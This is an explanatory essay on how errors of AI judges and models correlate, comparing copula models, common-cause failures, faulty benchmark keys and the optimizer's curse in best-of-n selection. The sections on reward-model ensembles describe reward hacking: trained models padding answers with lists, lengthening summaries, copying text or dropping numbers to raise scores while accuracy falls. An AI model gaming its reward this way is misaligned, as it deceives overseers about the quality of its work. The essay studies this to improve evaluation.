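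The same model also implies that a majority of nine such judges would be right on about 71% of items, and a majority of infinitely many on about 72%. Kohli's panel was right on 72.0%. The match is partly luck, because Kohli's judges chose between three labels, and wrong votes split between two labels are less likely to outvote the correct one than the model assumes.

The calculation also ignores that judges differ in error rate and pairs of judges differ in correlation. Anyone with the individual votes could fit all 36 latent correlations separately, as Turkmen and colleagues did. One successful prediction for nine judges does not show that the Gaussian copula works for every panel, and a one-factor normal model has predicted far too few joint failures for some larger pools of answering models.

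### A Student-t copula fitted to model failures

No published study appears to have fitted a Student-t copula to the grades or errors of AI judges. The closest is *CopRoute* (Kasa, Kasa and Gupta, 2026), which studies models that answer questions. *CopRoute* is designed to call as few models as possible while keeping the risk that all of them are wrong below a target. The order of the calls therefore matters, and a good order gives priority to models that succeed where the previous ones fail.

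They tried a dozen ways of choosing this order, including a Gaussian and a Student-t copula. In both copulas, a model fails when its hidden variable falls below a threshold that matches its failure rate. They fitted each copula to a table of past failures, simulated new failures from it and chose the order that worked best on the simulated data. Their baseline was a simple count of observed failures, without a copula.

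Averaged over ten data sets and pools of up to 500 models, the t copula's order needed 1.8 more calls than the simple count, the Gaussian order needed 2.0 more, and a random order needed about eight more. In pools of up to 100 models, the t copula needed 0.7 fewer calls than the count, and the Gaussian needed 0.1 fewer. The t copula did slightly better than the Gaussian in each comparison, including when Kasa and colleagues used a different rule for when to stop calling models.

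This is only weak evidence for the t copula. The results measure how useful an order is, and two copulas can differ in how well they fit the failures but still rank the models in nearly the same order. The differences of 0.2 to 0.6 calls are also small. Kasa and colleagues prove that, for any number of models, pass-or-fail results identify the copula only on a grid of attainable points, and that its values elsewhere are generally not unique. The t copula's linked extremes are therefore an assumption about what lies between and beyond those points.

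### What graded scales add

A grading scale with more categories determines the copula's value at more points. If errors fall into K ordered categories, each judge has K − 1 cut-offs, so two judges' joint grades determine the copula at (K − 1)² interior points. That is one point for pass-or-fail grading, four for three categories and sixteen for five.

With at least two cut-offs, the Gaussian copula can fail to fit the grades. Suppose we grade the size of an error as well as its presence, and each judge's worst category of error covers 1% of all answers. We estimate ρ from the ordinary errors, as before, and then predict how often the worst errors coincide. When one judge makes a worst-category error, the other does too about 18% of the time under the Gaussian copula with ρ = 0.59, and about 34% of the time under the t copula with ν = 4 and ρ = 0.58. The t copula therefore predicts nearly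 twice as many shared worst-category errors, even though both models predict the same overall rate of shared errors.

Seeing the difference still takes many answers. With 1,000 answers, as in Kohli's main test, we would expect only about 2 shared worst-category errors in one case and 3 in the other.

With graded errors, researchers can also test the t copula's other distinctive prediction, an excess of extreme errors in opposite directions. On a scale from 1 to 5, one judge can give a 5 and another a 1 to an answer that deserves a 3. Pass-or-fail grades cannot reveal such a pair, because judges can err in only one direction on any given answer. If the answer deserves to fail, for example, every judge who errs is too generous.

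But a finer scale does not identify λ. Below the last cut-off, the copula is as unconstrained as it was with pass-or-fail grades. Within the worst 1% of errors, the shared ones could be the worst or the least bad, and the counts would be the same. A good fit at sixteen points is a reason to prefer one family of copulas to another, but any conclusion about λ then comes from the family chosen. This limitation is more serious for AI judges than for measurements such as river levels, because grades have a maximum, and a judge that gives a worthless answer 5 out of 5 cannot make a larger error.

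Coarse grades also interfere with the standard methods of fitting, which rely on ranks. Genest and Neslehova simulated pairs of small counts, with averages of 1 and 2, from a Clayton copula with its parameter θ equal to 2. This gives a lower tail dependence of 2^(−1/θ), or 0.71. They drew 10,000 samples of 100 pairs and estimated θ from Kendall's tau in each. The result depended on how they treated ties:

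| Treatment of ties | Average estimate of θ | Implied λ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tau | 1.26 | 0.58 |
| Tied pairs left out | 4.36 | 0.85 |
| Tau-b, a partial correction | 2.21 | 0.73 |
| Random noise added to break ties | 1.27 | 0.58 |

The average estimate was 2.04 with the original continuous values, which would not be available in practice. A five-point scale produces about as many ties as these counts did, so a researcher who ranked two judges' grades and fitted a copula in the usual way could get a badly wrong estimate. Adding random noise, a common remedy, did not help. Genest and Neslehova recommend a full maximum likelihood fit, which uses the probability of each combination of grades and so needs no ranks. They add that the exact conditions under which this fit can recover the parameter were still unknown.

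### Factor copulas for questionnaire data

Psychologists have for years compared copulas on coarse data from questionnaire responses. Each respondent answers many questions on a short ordered scale, just as each AI answer receives grades from many judges, so the respondents correspond to the AI answers and the questions to the judges.

The traditional model for such data is the threshold model with several cut-offs, in which every question depends on a hidden normal factor such as anxiety. Nikoloulopoulos and Joe (2015), in *Factor Copula Models for Item Response Data*, replaced the normal links between the factor and the questions with other copulas. In the language of judges, let V be the rank of an item on the shared factor, and let hⱼ(v) be the probability that judge j errs when V = v. Each hⱼ comes from the copula that links judge j to the factor. The probability that all k judges err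 is then

∫₀¹ h₁(v) × h₂(v) × … × h_k(v) dv.

If every link is Gaussian, this is the same integral as in the nine-judge calculation. A link with tail dependence, such as a Gumbel or Student-t copula, lets the model put more probability on joint extremes. Different judges can also have different links, which makes the model more flexible than a multivariate t copula, where one value of ν applies to the whole panel.

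Nikoloulopoulos and Joe found that the factor copulas fitted several sets of questionnaire data substantially better than the existing models did. Tail-dependent copulas can therefore improve on the Gaussian copula for grades as coarse as those AI judges give, at least when the data come from people.

They also offer an explanation for the extra joint extremes. The normal model makes sense if a respondent's answer reflects an average of many considerations. If people instead answer with their best or worst experience in mind, the hidden variable is a maximum or a minimum, and one end of the scale can have more joint extremes than a normal model allows. A judge that grades an essay by its worst flaw would do something similar, which would favour a copula that links only low grades.

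*Bi-factor and second-order copula models for item response data* (2021) gives a different reason, which would produce extra joint extremes at both ends. Respondents may come from a mixture of populations, such as different places or genders, and the joint distribution can then resemble a Student-t. The same might happen on a benchmark that mixes clear items with confusing ones.

The analogy is imperfect because a questionnaire about anxiety has no answer key, so these models describe answers rather than errors. To study the mistakes AI judges share, we would have to fit the models to the judges' errors, measured against an outside reference, instead of to their raw grades.

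Factor copulas also assume that the questions are independent once we know the factor. Kadhem and Nikoloulopoulos (2023), in *Factor tree copula models for item response data*, warn that the models are not robust when this assumption fails, so they add direct links between questions. AI judges are likely to violate the assumption. In Turkmen and colleagues' data, models from the same family had much higher latent correlations than models from different families, so one shared factor could not account for all of their common errors. If a factor copula omits those family links, a tail-dependent link to the main factor might fit better only because it compensates for the omission.

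## When every model fails at once: tail dependence or a common cause

The Gaussian copula predicted the joint failures of Kohli's nine judges almost exactly, but it predicts too few joint failures for a much larger pool. Josef Chen's *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* tested 67 models from 21 providers on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. The models answered questions rather than grading work, so the study bears on judges only indirectly. But questions that every model fails stand out more clearly in a larger pool.

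All 67 models attempted 330 of the problems, and all 67 were wrong on 17 of them. That is 5.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.0% to 8.1%. Chen fitted three copulas to the rates at which pairs of models failed together, then used each one to predict how often the whole pool would fail:

| Copula | Problems that all 67 models fail |
|---|---|
| Gaussian, one shared factor (latent correlation 0.78) | 2.1% |
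| Gaussian, separate correlation for each pair | 2.3% |
| Clayton (λ = 0.69) | 2.6% |
| Observed | 5.2% |

The observed rate is about 2.5 times the one-factor prediction (90% interval 1.7 to 3.4). Using a separate correlation for each pair barely narrows the gap. The pairwise estimates did not form a valid correlation matrix, so Chen used the nearest valid one. Its correlations are slightly lower, which may exaggerate the remaining gap.

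The Clayton copula is the important test because it strongly links the lower extremes, which here are the failures. If the Gaussian copula fell short only because it has no tail dependence, the Clayton copula should have come much closer to 5.2%, but it closed about a sixth of the gap.

The gap looks far larger if we put the wrong correlation into the Gaussian formula. The models' right-or-wrong records had an average plain correlation of 0.53, which is lower than the latent correlation of 0.78 for the reasons given in the discussion of pass-or-fail grades. With 0.53, the formula predicts 0.16%, and the observed rate is 32 times that. Chen made this mistake in an earlier version of the analysis. The prediction of 0.11% for 15 models, against 3.3% observed, was calculated the same way, so most of that thirtyfold gap comes from using the wrong correlation.

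On a harder set of 298 problems, all 67 models failed on 13, or 4.4% (interval 2.3% to 7.3%). This was 8.3 times the one-factor prediction. The ratio was that high mainly because the latent correlation was lower, at 0.69, which made the prediction smaller. With a correlation of 0.78, the ratio would have been 3.3.

Chen also drew random subsets of the 67 models, 60 of each size. The ratio of observed to predicted joint failures was necessarily 1.0 for pairs, because the copula was matched to them. It rose steadily with subset size, to about 2.5 for the full pool. Kohli's nine judges may have shown no gap because there were too few of them.

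### Items that defeat everyone

Chen's explanation is a common cause: some problems defeat every model, for whatever reason. Suppose that 3% of items are like this, and that on the other 97% each model errs independently 10% of the time. A single model is then wrong on 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.1 = 12.7% of items. Two models are both wrong on 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.01 = 3.97%, which gives an error correlation of only 0.21. For m models, the rate is

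0.03 + 0.97 × 0.1ᵐ.

A Gaussian copula with a latent correlation of 0.42 has the same error rate and the same rate of joint failure for pairs. So does a Clayton copula with λ = 0.15. The three models agree about pairs and about nothing larger:

| Number of models | Common cause | Gaussian | Clayton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.97% | 3.97% | 3.97% |
| 3 | 3.10% | 1.79% | 1.76% |
| 5 | 3.00% | 0.60% | 0.57% |
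| 10 | 3.00% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| 67 | 3.00% | 0.002% | 0.0007% |

Under the common-cause model, adding models soon stops reducing joint failures, because nearly all the remaining ones occur on the 3% of items that every model fails. The correlation of 0.21 does not show this limit.

Software engineers faced the same problem in the 1980s. To make critical systems safer, some proposed having several teams write the same program separately and using the majority output. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program from the same specification. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million simulated inputs. Each was right on more than 99% of them, and six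 never failed. Yet two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if failures were independent, and eight versions failed together on two of the inputs.

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had explained a year earlier how this could happen, in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (1985). Let d be the difficulty of an input, meaning the probability that a newly written program fails on it. Programs written separately fail independently on any given input, so the chance that two of them both fail on a random input is

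average of d² = (average of d)² + variance of d.

Separately written programs therefore fail together more often than independence predicts whenever some inputs are harder than others. For m programs, the chance that all of them fail is the average of dᵐ. The common-cause example is the special case where d is 1 for 3% of items and 0.1 for the rest.

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that each input is equally difficult for every program. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller relaxed this assumption in 1989. If teams use different methods, an input that is hard for one method may be easy for another, and programs can fail together even less often than they would if their failures were independent. People who mix judges from different developers hope for this effect, though Kohli's panel gained little from mixing them.

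### Three graders with identical pairs

Even a perfect record of how every pair of graders behaves does not determine how often the whole panel fails. Three graders are enough to prove this. Suppose each is wrong on half the items, and compare two possible panels:

| Pattern | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 25% | 0% |
| Only the first wrong | 0% | 25% |
| Only the second wrong | 0% | 25% |
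| Only the third wrong | 0% | 25% |
| Only the first right | 25% | 0% |
| Only the second right | 25% | 0% |
| Only the third right | 25% | 0% |
| All three wrong | 0% | 25% |

The number of errors on an item is always even in panel A and always odd in panel B, so mathematicians call this a parity example. For any two graders in either panel, each of the four combinations of right and wrong occurs on 25% of items, as with two independent coin tosses. But all three graders are wrong on 25% of items in panel B and on none in panel A.

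The same thing can happen at lower error rates. If three independent graders are each wrong on 30% of items, all three are wrong on 2.7%. We can shift probability between the patterns with an even number of errors and those with an odd number without changing the joint distribution of errors for any two graders. This can move the rate at which all three fail anywhere from 0% to 9%.

Chen uses a parity example to prove that no formula based on pairwise correlations, plain or latent, can determine how often a whole pool fails. Estimating every pairwise correlation separately therefore could not guarantee a better prediction for the 67 models. Kasa and colleagues simulated pools built from parity triples and compared ways of deciding which models to call first. The two methods that relied on pairwise statistics did not beat a ranking by accuracy in any of the 15 settings. Counting complete patterns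 of failure beat that ranking in three of them.

There is no obvious reason for real AI models to err in parity patterns. The common-cause and Gaussian models in the previous table are a more realistic comparison. They also give the same probability that any two AI models fail together, but their probabilities that all 67 fail together differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

### Why tail dependence gives no floor

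Chen's account of the mechanism is partly mistaken. Chen argues that the Gaussian prediction shrinks to zero in a large pool because λ is zero, and that any positive tail dependence would therefore make the Gaussian copula underpredict more and more as the pool grows. But λ describes how two models behave together as the definition of "extreme" becomes stricter, whereas the pool argument keeps the error rate fixed and adds models. These are different limits, and a copula that is accurate in one can be inaccurate in the other.

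In Eckhardt and Lee's formula, the chance that all m models fail an item is the average of dᵐ across items, where d is the chance that a model fails a given item. If d is 0.9, dᵐ is 0.35 for ten models and 0.0009 for 67. As m grows, dᵐ shrinks to zero unless d is exactly 1, so the average falls to a floor equal to the share of items that every model is certain to fail.

None of the three copula families contains such items. In the one-factor Gaussian model, d is p(U), the probability of error once we know the shared factor U, and it is below 1 for any value of U. In the Student-t version, it is also below 1 for any value of the shared divisor S. In the Clayton model, each item has a random positive number V, and

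d = exp(−V × (q^(−θ) − 1)),

where q is the error rate and θ the copula's parameter. Since V is never exactly zero, d never reaches 1. Joint failure therefore falls to zero in all three models as the pool grows, although λ is zero in the first and positive in the other two.

Tail dependence does not even guarantee a slower fall. For the Clayton copula, the share of items that all m models fail is

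(m × (q^(−θ) − 1) + 1)^(−1/θ).

In the example with 67 models, this is less than half the Gaussian figure, even though only the Clayton copula is tail-dependent.

Chen's simulations also suggest that a common cause, and not tail dependence as such, makes every model fail at once, and the paper states this plainly elsewhere. When Clayton copulas generated the failures of 53 models, a Gaussian prediction based on plain correlations was too low by a factor of 4.0 for λ = 0.71 and by only 2.6 for λ = 0.84. When a common cause defeated every model on 5% of items, the prediction was too low by a factor of more than ten million.

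But the real data do not show that a floor exists. If every model fails an item with probability 0.999, all 67 will fail it about 94% of the time, so one run of 67 models is not enough to tell an impossible item from a very hard one. Results from larger pools give some reason to doubt that there is a floor. On a set of intermediate algebra problems, Kasa and colleagues found that every model failed on 40% of questions in pools of 100 models, 35% in pools of 200, 25% in pools of 300 and 22% in pools of 500. The share was still falling at 500 models, so if those questions have a floor, it is below 22%.

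Chen's result supports only the claim that MATH-500 has more problems that nearly every model fails than normally distributed difficulty would produce, and that a Clayton copula does not account for them either. The result doesn't rule out tail dependence, because a common cause and tail-dependent errors could both be present.

### Wrong keys and unread answers

A wrong answer key is the simplest common cause. One question in GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, is how many apples two neighbours eat in 30 days if each eats four a day. The answer is 240, but the key lists 150. Every model that calculates correctly will be marked wrong, so the more accurate the models are, the more of them will fail together.

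The gap on MATH-500 is small enough for such errors to matter. The one-factor Gaussian copula predicts about 7 joint failures in 330 problems, and Chen observed 17. The difference is about ten problems, or 3% of the set.

Chen doesn't report checking the answer keys for those 17 problems, and there are signs of a grading problem. The best of the 67 models scored only 83.6%. More than a year earlier, *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) had noted that the best accuracy on MATH, the larger set from which MATH-500 comes, already exceeded 90%. Chen left out "thinking" versions of the models, which may explain part of the difference. But an earlier version of Chen's grading program had misread long answers so badly that one model's score was off by 26 percentage points.

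Automatic graders often reject correct answers because of their format. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) includes a hand check of two grading programs on MATH-500. Both rejected the plain answer "C" because the answer key had the letter in brackets inside formatting code. One also rejected a correct fraction because the model had used a different command to display it. If all 67 models answer with the plain letter, a grader that rejects it will fail all of them.

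Removing faulty problems would lower the predicted number of joint failures as well as the observed 17, because faulty problems raise the correlation that the prediction depends on. Chen's figures imply that the average model was wrong on about 23% of the problems. If ten of the 17 were faulty, removing them would leave seven joint failures and lower the Gaussian prediction to about 3.5. Seven is still twice the prediction, but chance alone would produce seven or more about one time in 15.

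Vendrow and colleagues rechecked parts of 15 older benchmarks by inspecting every question that at least one leading model got wrong. They found errors in about 5% of GSM8K, and on most of the benchmarks, label errors and badly written questions accounted for more than half of the models' apparent failures. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) found faulty questions that their review had missed in GSM8K and another of the 15 benchmarks. Many of the answer keys for these questions treated percentage growth as if it added the same amount each year.

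Real failures were also common. Vendrow and colleagues give the example of someone who stirs coffee with a pen, which turns out badly "because it got full of ink". Asked whether "it" means the pen or the coffee, most of the models they tested chose the pen, although the answer key correctly lists the coffee.

A search for items that every model fails will also turn up faulty items. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) looked for problems that a group of open models could not solve in 1,024 attempts. It started with 53,682 candidates, had to filter for problems that were correct and unambiguous, and lists common ways in which automatic checkers reject right answers. For physics benchmarks, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) attributes each apparent failure to the model, the grader or the benchmark, and counts only the model's own errors against it. Chen's 17 problems also need to be checked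 for grader and benchmark errors.

### When every judge disagrees with the key

For judges, the best evidence on this question comes from *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026). Land and Bikel ran 114 models on 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. On about 14,600 of these items, the models acted as judges and chose the best of two or four responses. Six were reward models, which are trained to score answers, and the rest were ordinary language models.

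All 108 judges disagreed with the key on 27 items, all from the judging benchmarks and about 0.2% of the items there. Land and Bikel inspected all 27 by hand and concluded that the key was wrong on 22 and debatable on the other five. They found no clear case in which the key was right and all the judges were wrong.

This suggests that when a very large panel unanimously contradicts the key, the key is the first thing to check. But the count of 22 depends partly on judgement. In 13 of these cases, the response marked better in the key was a single sentence and the other was a full answer, such as a one-line summary of how to make escargot against a complete recipe. The items come from RM-Bench, which pairs short, accurate responses with long ones that contain planted errors, to test whether judges prefer style to substance. Land and Bikel argue that the short responses leave out so much that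 they no longer answer the question. A reader who took the planted errors more seriously might conclude that all 108 judges shared a bias towards long answers.

Wrong keys can also spread from one benchmark to another. In one textbook problem, a hawk drops its prey, which travels 209.1 metres along its curved path. In MMLU-Pro's multiple-choice version, the key is 198.7. JudgeBench, which tests judges, reused that key and labelled a response of 198.7 as correct. A judge that worked out the right distance would find both responses in the pair wrong, and could agree with the key only by luck.

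Land and Bikel also developed a statistical test for wrong keys. For each item, they fit a curve relating a model's general ability to its chance of agreeing with the key. They fit it twice, once assuming that an extremely able model would always agree with the key and once assuming that it never would. If the second curve fits better, stronger models agree with the key less often, which makes the key suspect. Among the 200 most suspicious items, excluding those that were a matter of taste, GPT-5.4 judged 95% to be mislabelled.

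The test can't show what caused a unanimous failure. When every model gets an item wrong, the results don't distinguish strong models from weak ones, and Land and Bikel leave such items out of the fit. The test can also flag a hard question as faulty, so someone still has to read the question. It flagged six of 165 questions from GPQA-Diamond, graduate-level science questions that Land and Bikel treated as correctly labelled. On those six, weak models seemed to guess while strong ones agreed on a tempting wrong option.

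### Multiple choice and free answers

The format of a task also affects how often models all fail together. Chen gave GPQA-Diamond questions to 52 models in their usual multiple-choice form. At least one model was right on each of the 130 questions that all of them answered, so the true rate of joint failure is probably below 3%. Chen then removed the options and had 18 models answer in their own words. Five AI judges graded each answer against the key by majority vote. All 18 models failed on ten of the 79 questions with complete results, or 12.7% (interval 6.2% to 22.0%). In multiple-choice form, at least one model had answered each of those 79 questions correctly.

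The smaller pool makes joint failure more likely, but the task also became harder. Among 11 models that took both versions, average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%. Guessing explains part of the change. If 18 models knew nothing and guessed independently among four options, all would be wrong only 0.6% of the time, so some model can get a multiple-choice question right even when none knows the answer.

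A judge that chooses between pass and fail has an even better chance of guessing right, which may be one reason Land and Bikel's judges so rarely failed together. But guessing doesn't prevent shared failures when something in the answer misleads every judge in the same direction, as the padded lists did in Zheng and colleagues' experiment.

The free-answer result also depends on the judges. The number of joint failures fell from ten to three when one favourable verdict out of five was enough to count an answer as correct, and rose to 19 when all five judges had to accept it. On seven of the ten questions, at least one judge had accepted some model's answer and the majority had overruled it. If the majority was wrong on one of these questions, the 18 models did not all fail it, and the apparent joint failure came from an error shared by most of the judges.

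Removing the answer options can also create a common cause of failure. One GPQA-Diamond question asks which of four molecules has a certain symmetry. Without the list, a model could name a different molecule that has that symmetry and still not match the answer key. Chen does not report excluding such questions.

A third test guards better against faulty items. Chen gave 18 models 63 difficult programming problems and ran their programs on hidden test cases. Each problem had a known solution that passed the same tests, so none was impossible. All 18 models failed on five of the 63 (7.9%, interval 2.6% to 17.6%), about 3.1 times the one-factor Gaussian prediction. This is the study's best evidence that the gap does not come only from wrong answer keys. But with a separate correlation for each pair of models, the ratio fell to 1.7, and five problems are too few to estimate it precisely.

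### Why routing says little about tails

A Student-t copula could still describe models' failures better than a Gaussian one, even if neither produces a floor. The experiments by Kasa and colleagues, who used both copulas to decide in what order to call models, might seem to test this. The results vary with the size of the pool. The table shows how many more calls each copula's order needed than an order based on simply counting past failures, so negative numbers favour the copula:

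| Models in the pool | Student-t | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | +0.42 | +0.54 |
| 100 | −0.68 | −0.09 |
| 200 | −0.35 | +1.08 |
| 300 | +3.94 | +3.35 |
| 500 | +4.63 | +4.13 |

The t copula's small overall lead over the Gaussian came from pools of up to 200 models. In the two largest pools, it lost to the Gaussian, and both did worse than simple counting. Kasa and colleagues suggest that a more complex statistical model helps only when there are many past questions for each model in the pool. They do not report the degrees of freedom, so we cannot tell how much tail dependence the t copula had.

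Even a clear win for the t copula would have been weak evidence about tails. If every model fails a question, every order goes through the whole pool, so the question adds the same number of calls to each order and doesn't affect the comparison.

Kasa and colleagues also tried to use joint failures to decide when to stop calling more models. Their basic rule multiplied the models' individual chances of failure, as if the models failed independently. A second rule corrected this product using the rate at which the same models had failed together on past questions. Across 187 combinations of data set, pool size and target, the correction saved calls in 21, added calls in 62 and made no difference in 104. It was least reliable late in the calling order, where it was most needed, because the models called by then had all failed together on very few past questions.

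## Which extremes matter: large errors, selected answers and high stakes

Counts of joint failures weight every item equally. People who worry that AI judges fail together when it matters most may mean the largest grading errors, the highest-scored answers, or the answers where a wrong grade does the most harm. These are often different answers, and tail dependence between errors concerns only the largest errors.

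### Large errors, high scores and costly mistakes

Suppose two judges grade five answers out of 10, and the panel passes any answer with an average score of at least 6.

| Answer | Reference grade | Judge A | Judge B | Average error | Harm from a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slogan for a bakery | 2 | 7 | 6 | +4.5 | Trivial |
| Proof of a theorem | 9 | 10 | 9 | +0.5 | Small |
| Holiday itinerary | 7 | 6 | 7 | −0.5 | Small |
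| Summary of a news story | 6 | 7 | 6 | +0.5 | Small |
| Dose of a child's medicine | 5 | 6 | 6 | +1 | Severe |

The judges make their largest shared error on the slogan, where it hardly matters. The proof gets the highest score, and that score is nearly correct. Both judges are off by only one point on the medical advice, an ordinary error, but it is enough for them to pass advice that is unsafe.

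λ depends only on the ranks of the errors, so it would stay the same if we swapped the harm done by the slogan and the medicine. A panel with λ = 0 could therefore still regularly pass dangerous advice.

When harm is very uneven, the ordinary error rate on a few items can matter more than anything in the tail. Suppose a wrong verdict does 1,000 units of harm on each of ten answers and 1 unit on each of the other 990, and the panel is wrong 5% of the time on both kinds. The expected harm is 500 units from the ten high-stakes answers and about 50 from the rest. Halving the error rate on the ten would prevent about five times as much harm as removing every error on the other 990. But ten answers in a thousand are too few to have much effect on an estimate of λ.

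### Why the highest-scored answer is often overrated

AI developers often use judges to choose between answers. In best-of-n selection, a model writes n answers to the same question, a judge or panel scores them, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Choosing a high score also tends to choose a generous error, as in this example with three answers:

| Answer | Deserved grade | Judge A | Judge B | Panel average |
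|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and correct | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Correct but incomplete | 6 | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| Wrong, with invented citations | 5 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Judge A alone would choose the incomplete answer, which it overrates by three points. Averaging the two judges' scores reduces that error, and adding judges with independent errors would bring the answer's average closer to 6. But both judges overrate the answer with invented citations, so the worst answer gets the highest average. Adding judges with the same weakness would not change that result.

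The general effect is known as the optimizer's curse. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives a formula for its size when quality and errors are normally distributed. If the answers' true quality has variance 1 and the panel's average error has variance V, the winner's score exceeds its true quality on average by

mₙ × V / √(1 + V),

where mₙ is the expected largest value among n standard normal draws. The winner's true quality is on average mₙ / √(1 + V) above that of a randomly chosen answer. For 16 answers, Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give mₙ as about 1.77. If each judge's error has variance 1, Kish's formula supplies V for the whole panel:

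| Panel | Winner's overstatement | Winner's true quality above average |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Nine judges, error correlation 0.4 | 0.68 | 1.46 |
| Unlimited judges, error correlation 0.4 | 0.60 | 1.49 |
| Nine judges, independent errors | 0.19 | 1.68 |
| Perfect grading | 0 | 1.77 |

The nine correlated judges cut the overstatement almost in half, but the chosen answer improves by only 0.2. An unlimited number of such judges would do little better. All the errors in this table are normal, with λ = 0, so averaging fails to remove shared errors even when there is no tail dependence.

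When a search picks the highest-scoring of very many answers, tail dependence would make a panel of judges overstate the winner's quality by more. Suppose that nine judges' errors are uncorrelated and each follows a Student-t distribution with four degrees of freedom. If the errors are independent, the panel's average error exceeds a very high threshold about 1/729 as often as a single judge's error does. If the judges instead share a divisor that varies from answer to answer, as in the t copula, the fraction is about 1/81. With enough equally good answers, the panel would then overstate the winner's quality by about 1.7 times as much as it would with independent errors. With 16 answers, the difference would be small.

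Some shared errors could produce strong tail dependence across a benchmark without affecting which answers are selected. For example, if all the judges add three points to every answer about wine, the highest-scoring answer to each wine question stays the same. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) therefore separates errors that affect every answer to a question equally from errors that differ between answers.

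For the same reason, a judge can agree fairly well with a reference overall and still choose badly. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 questions. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores across all answers, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same question. Choosing its top-scored answer achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved.

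Much of this loss came from ties, because GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores. In a separate test, asking it to compare two answers directly raised the share of the possible gain achieved from 21% to 61%. A poor choice therefore does not always mean that the grader made an extreme error.

Luck can also produce an optimizer's curse when no judge is involved. Hu and Tang let language models rewrite their own instructions and keep each version that scored better on a small set of questions. The final version's score on that set exceeded its accuracy on new questions by 13 to 20 percentage points when the set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. More questions reduce this kind of error, but they do not correct a bias that judges share, such as a preference for answers with invented citations.

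### What ensembles of reward models fixed

Developers also use reward models to train language models. The reward model predicts which answers people prefer, and the language model learns to write answers that score highly. Reward hacking occurs when the language model raises its score by exploiting the reward model's errors instead of writing better answers. An ensemble is a panel of reward models that jointly score each answer.

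Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how much ensembles help. For each of three tasks and three model sizes, they trained 25 reward models from five base models, which differed only in their random starting values and the sample of text they had learned from. This let them compare ensembles of five reward models built on different base models with ensembles of five built on the same one.

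Ensembles did help. In one test, reward models chose the best of many summaries of Reddit posts, and a larger reward model compared each choice with an ordinary summary from the same language model. The larger model preferred the chosen summary 85.3% of the time when a single reward model chose it, 87.3% when an ensemble with one base model did, and 90% when an ensemble with five base models did. Ensembles with different base models were also the least prone to reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

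But some errors remained because every reward model in the ensemble made them. Language models trained as helpful assistants began to write lists in about half their answers, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the posts. In a task that rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong.

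Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moved the answers far from the examples that people had rated, to a region where all the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong way. This is a problem for any copula fitted to judges' errors on ordinary answers, because the dependence between errors can change once a language model starts to optimise against the judges. Correlation would not necessarily reveal this problem, since the reward models agreed less and less about how to rank answers during training but still shared these weaknesses.

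In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove that a language model trained on the average of n reward models approaches the model that an unlimited ensemble would produce, with a gap that shrinks like 1/√n. This limit is the best achievable model if the reward models' errors average out to zero, but if the reward models share a bias, the limit has that bias too.

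In one experiment, *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model to solve maths problems using scores from several evaluators. The scores were smoother than with one evaluator, and accuracy rose at first. With further training, accuracy fell while the evaluators' joint score kept rising. The same happened with a single evaluator.

Afrin and Shihab measured both the overstatement and the quality of the selected answers. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each maths problem, and every possible panel drawn from five judges chose among them. On a scale where a correct answer is worth 1, the full panel's overstatement was 0.107 lower on average than a single judge's. The full panel chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8), so the overstatement fell by more than the quality rose, as in the example with normal errors.

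On the 120 test problems, the full panel chose a correct answer 10% of the time, although at least one of the 32 answers was correct on about 37% of the problems. None of five alternative rules, such as taking the lowest score or giving more weight to less correlated judges, did detectably better than a plain average. The model that wrote the answers got about 3% of its attempts right, so the results may differ for stronger models.

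Disagreement between judges does not reveal errors they all share. Afrin and Shihab prove that if every judge overrates an answer by three points, the scores are identical to those of accurate judges grading an answer three points better.

None of these experiments estimated λ. Lists, length and copying raise every reward model's score, and they could do so whether or not the errors are tail-dependent.

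### Judges that accept too much

In best-of-n selection, an overly generous judge can make a bad answer win, while an overly harsh one can only remove a good answer. The direction of an error also matters in pass-or-fail grading. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) found that language models were much better at accepting valid work than at rejecting invalid work.

Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and the same 14 models then judged whether each piece was valid. Human experts checked the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but also rejected about 16% of the valid feedback.

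Jain and colleagues compared ways to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid. They measured each method by its maximum error, the largest gap between the estimated and true shares among the six models. The maximum error was 17.6 percentage points for the worst single judge and 14.8 for a majority vote. It was 2.8 for a minority veto, which rejects feedback if at least four of the 14 judges call it invalid.

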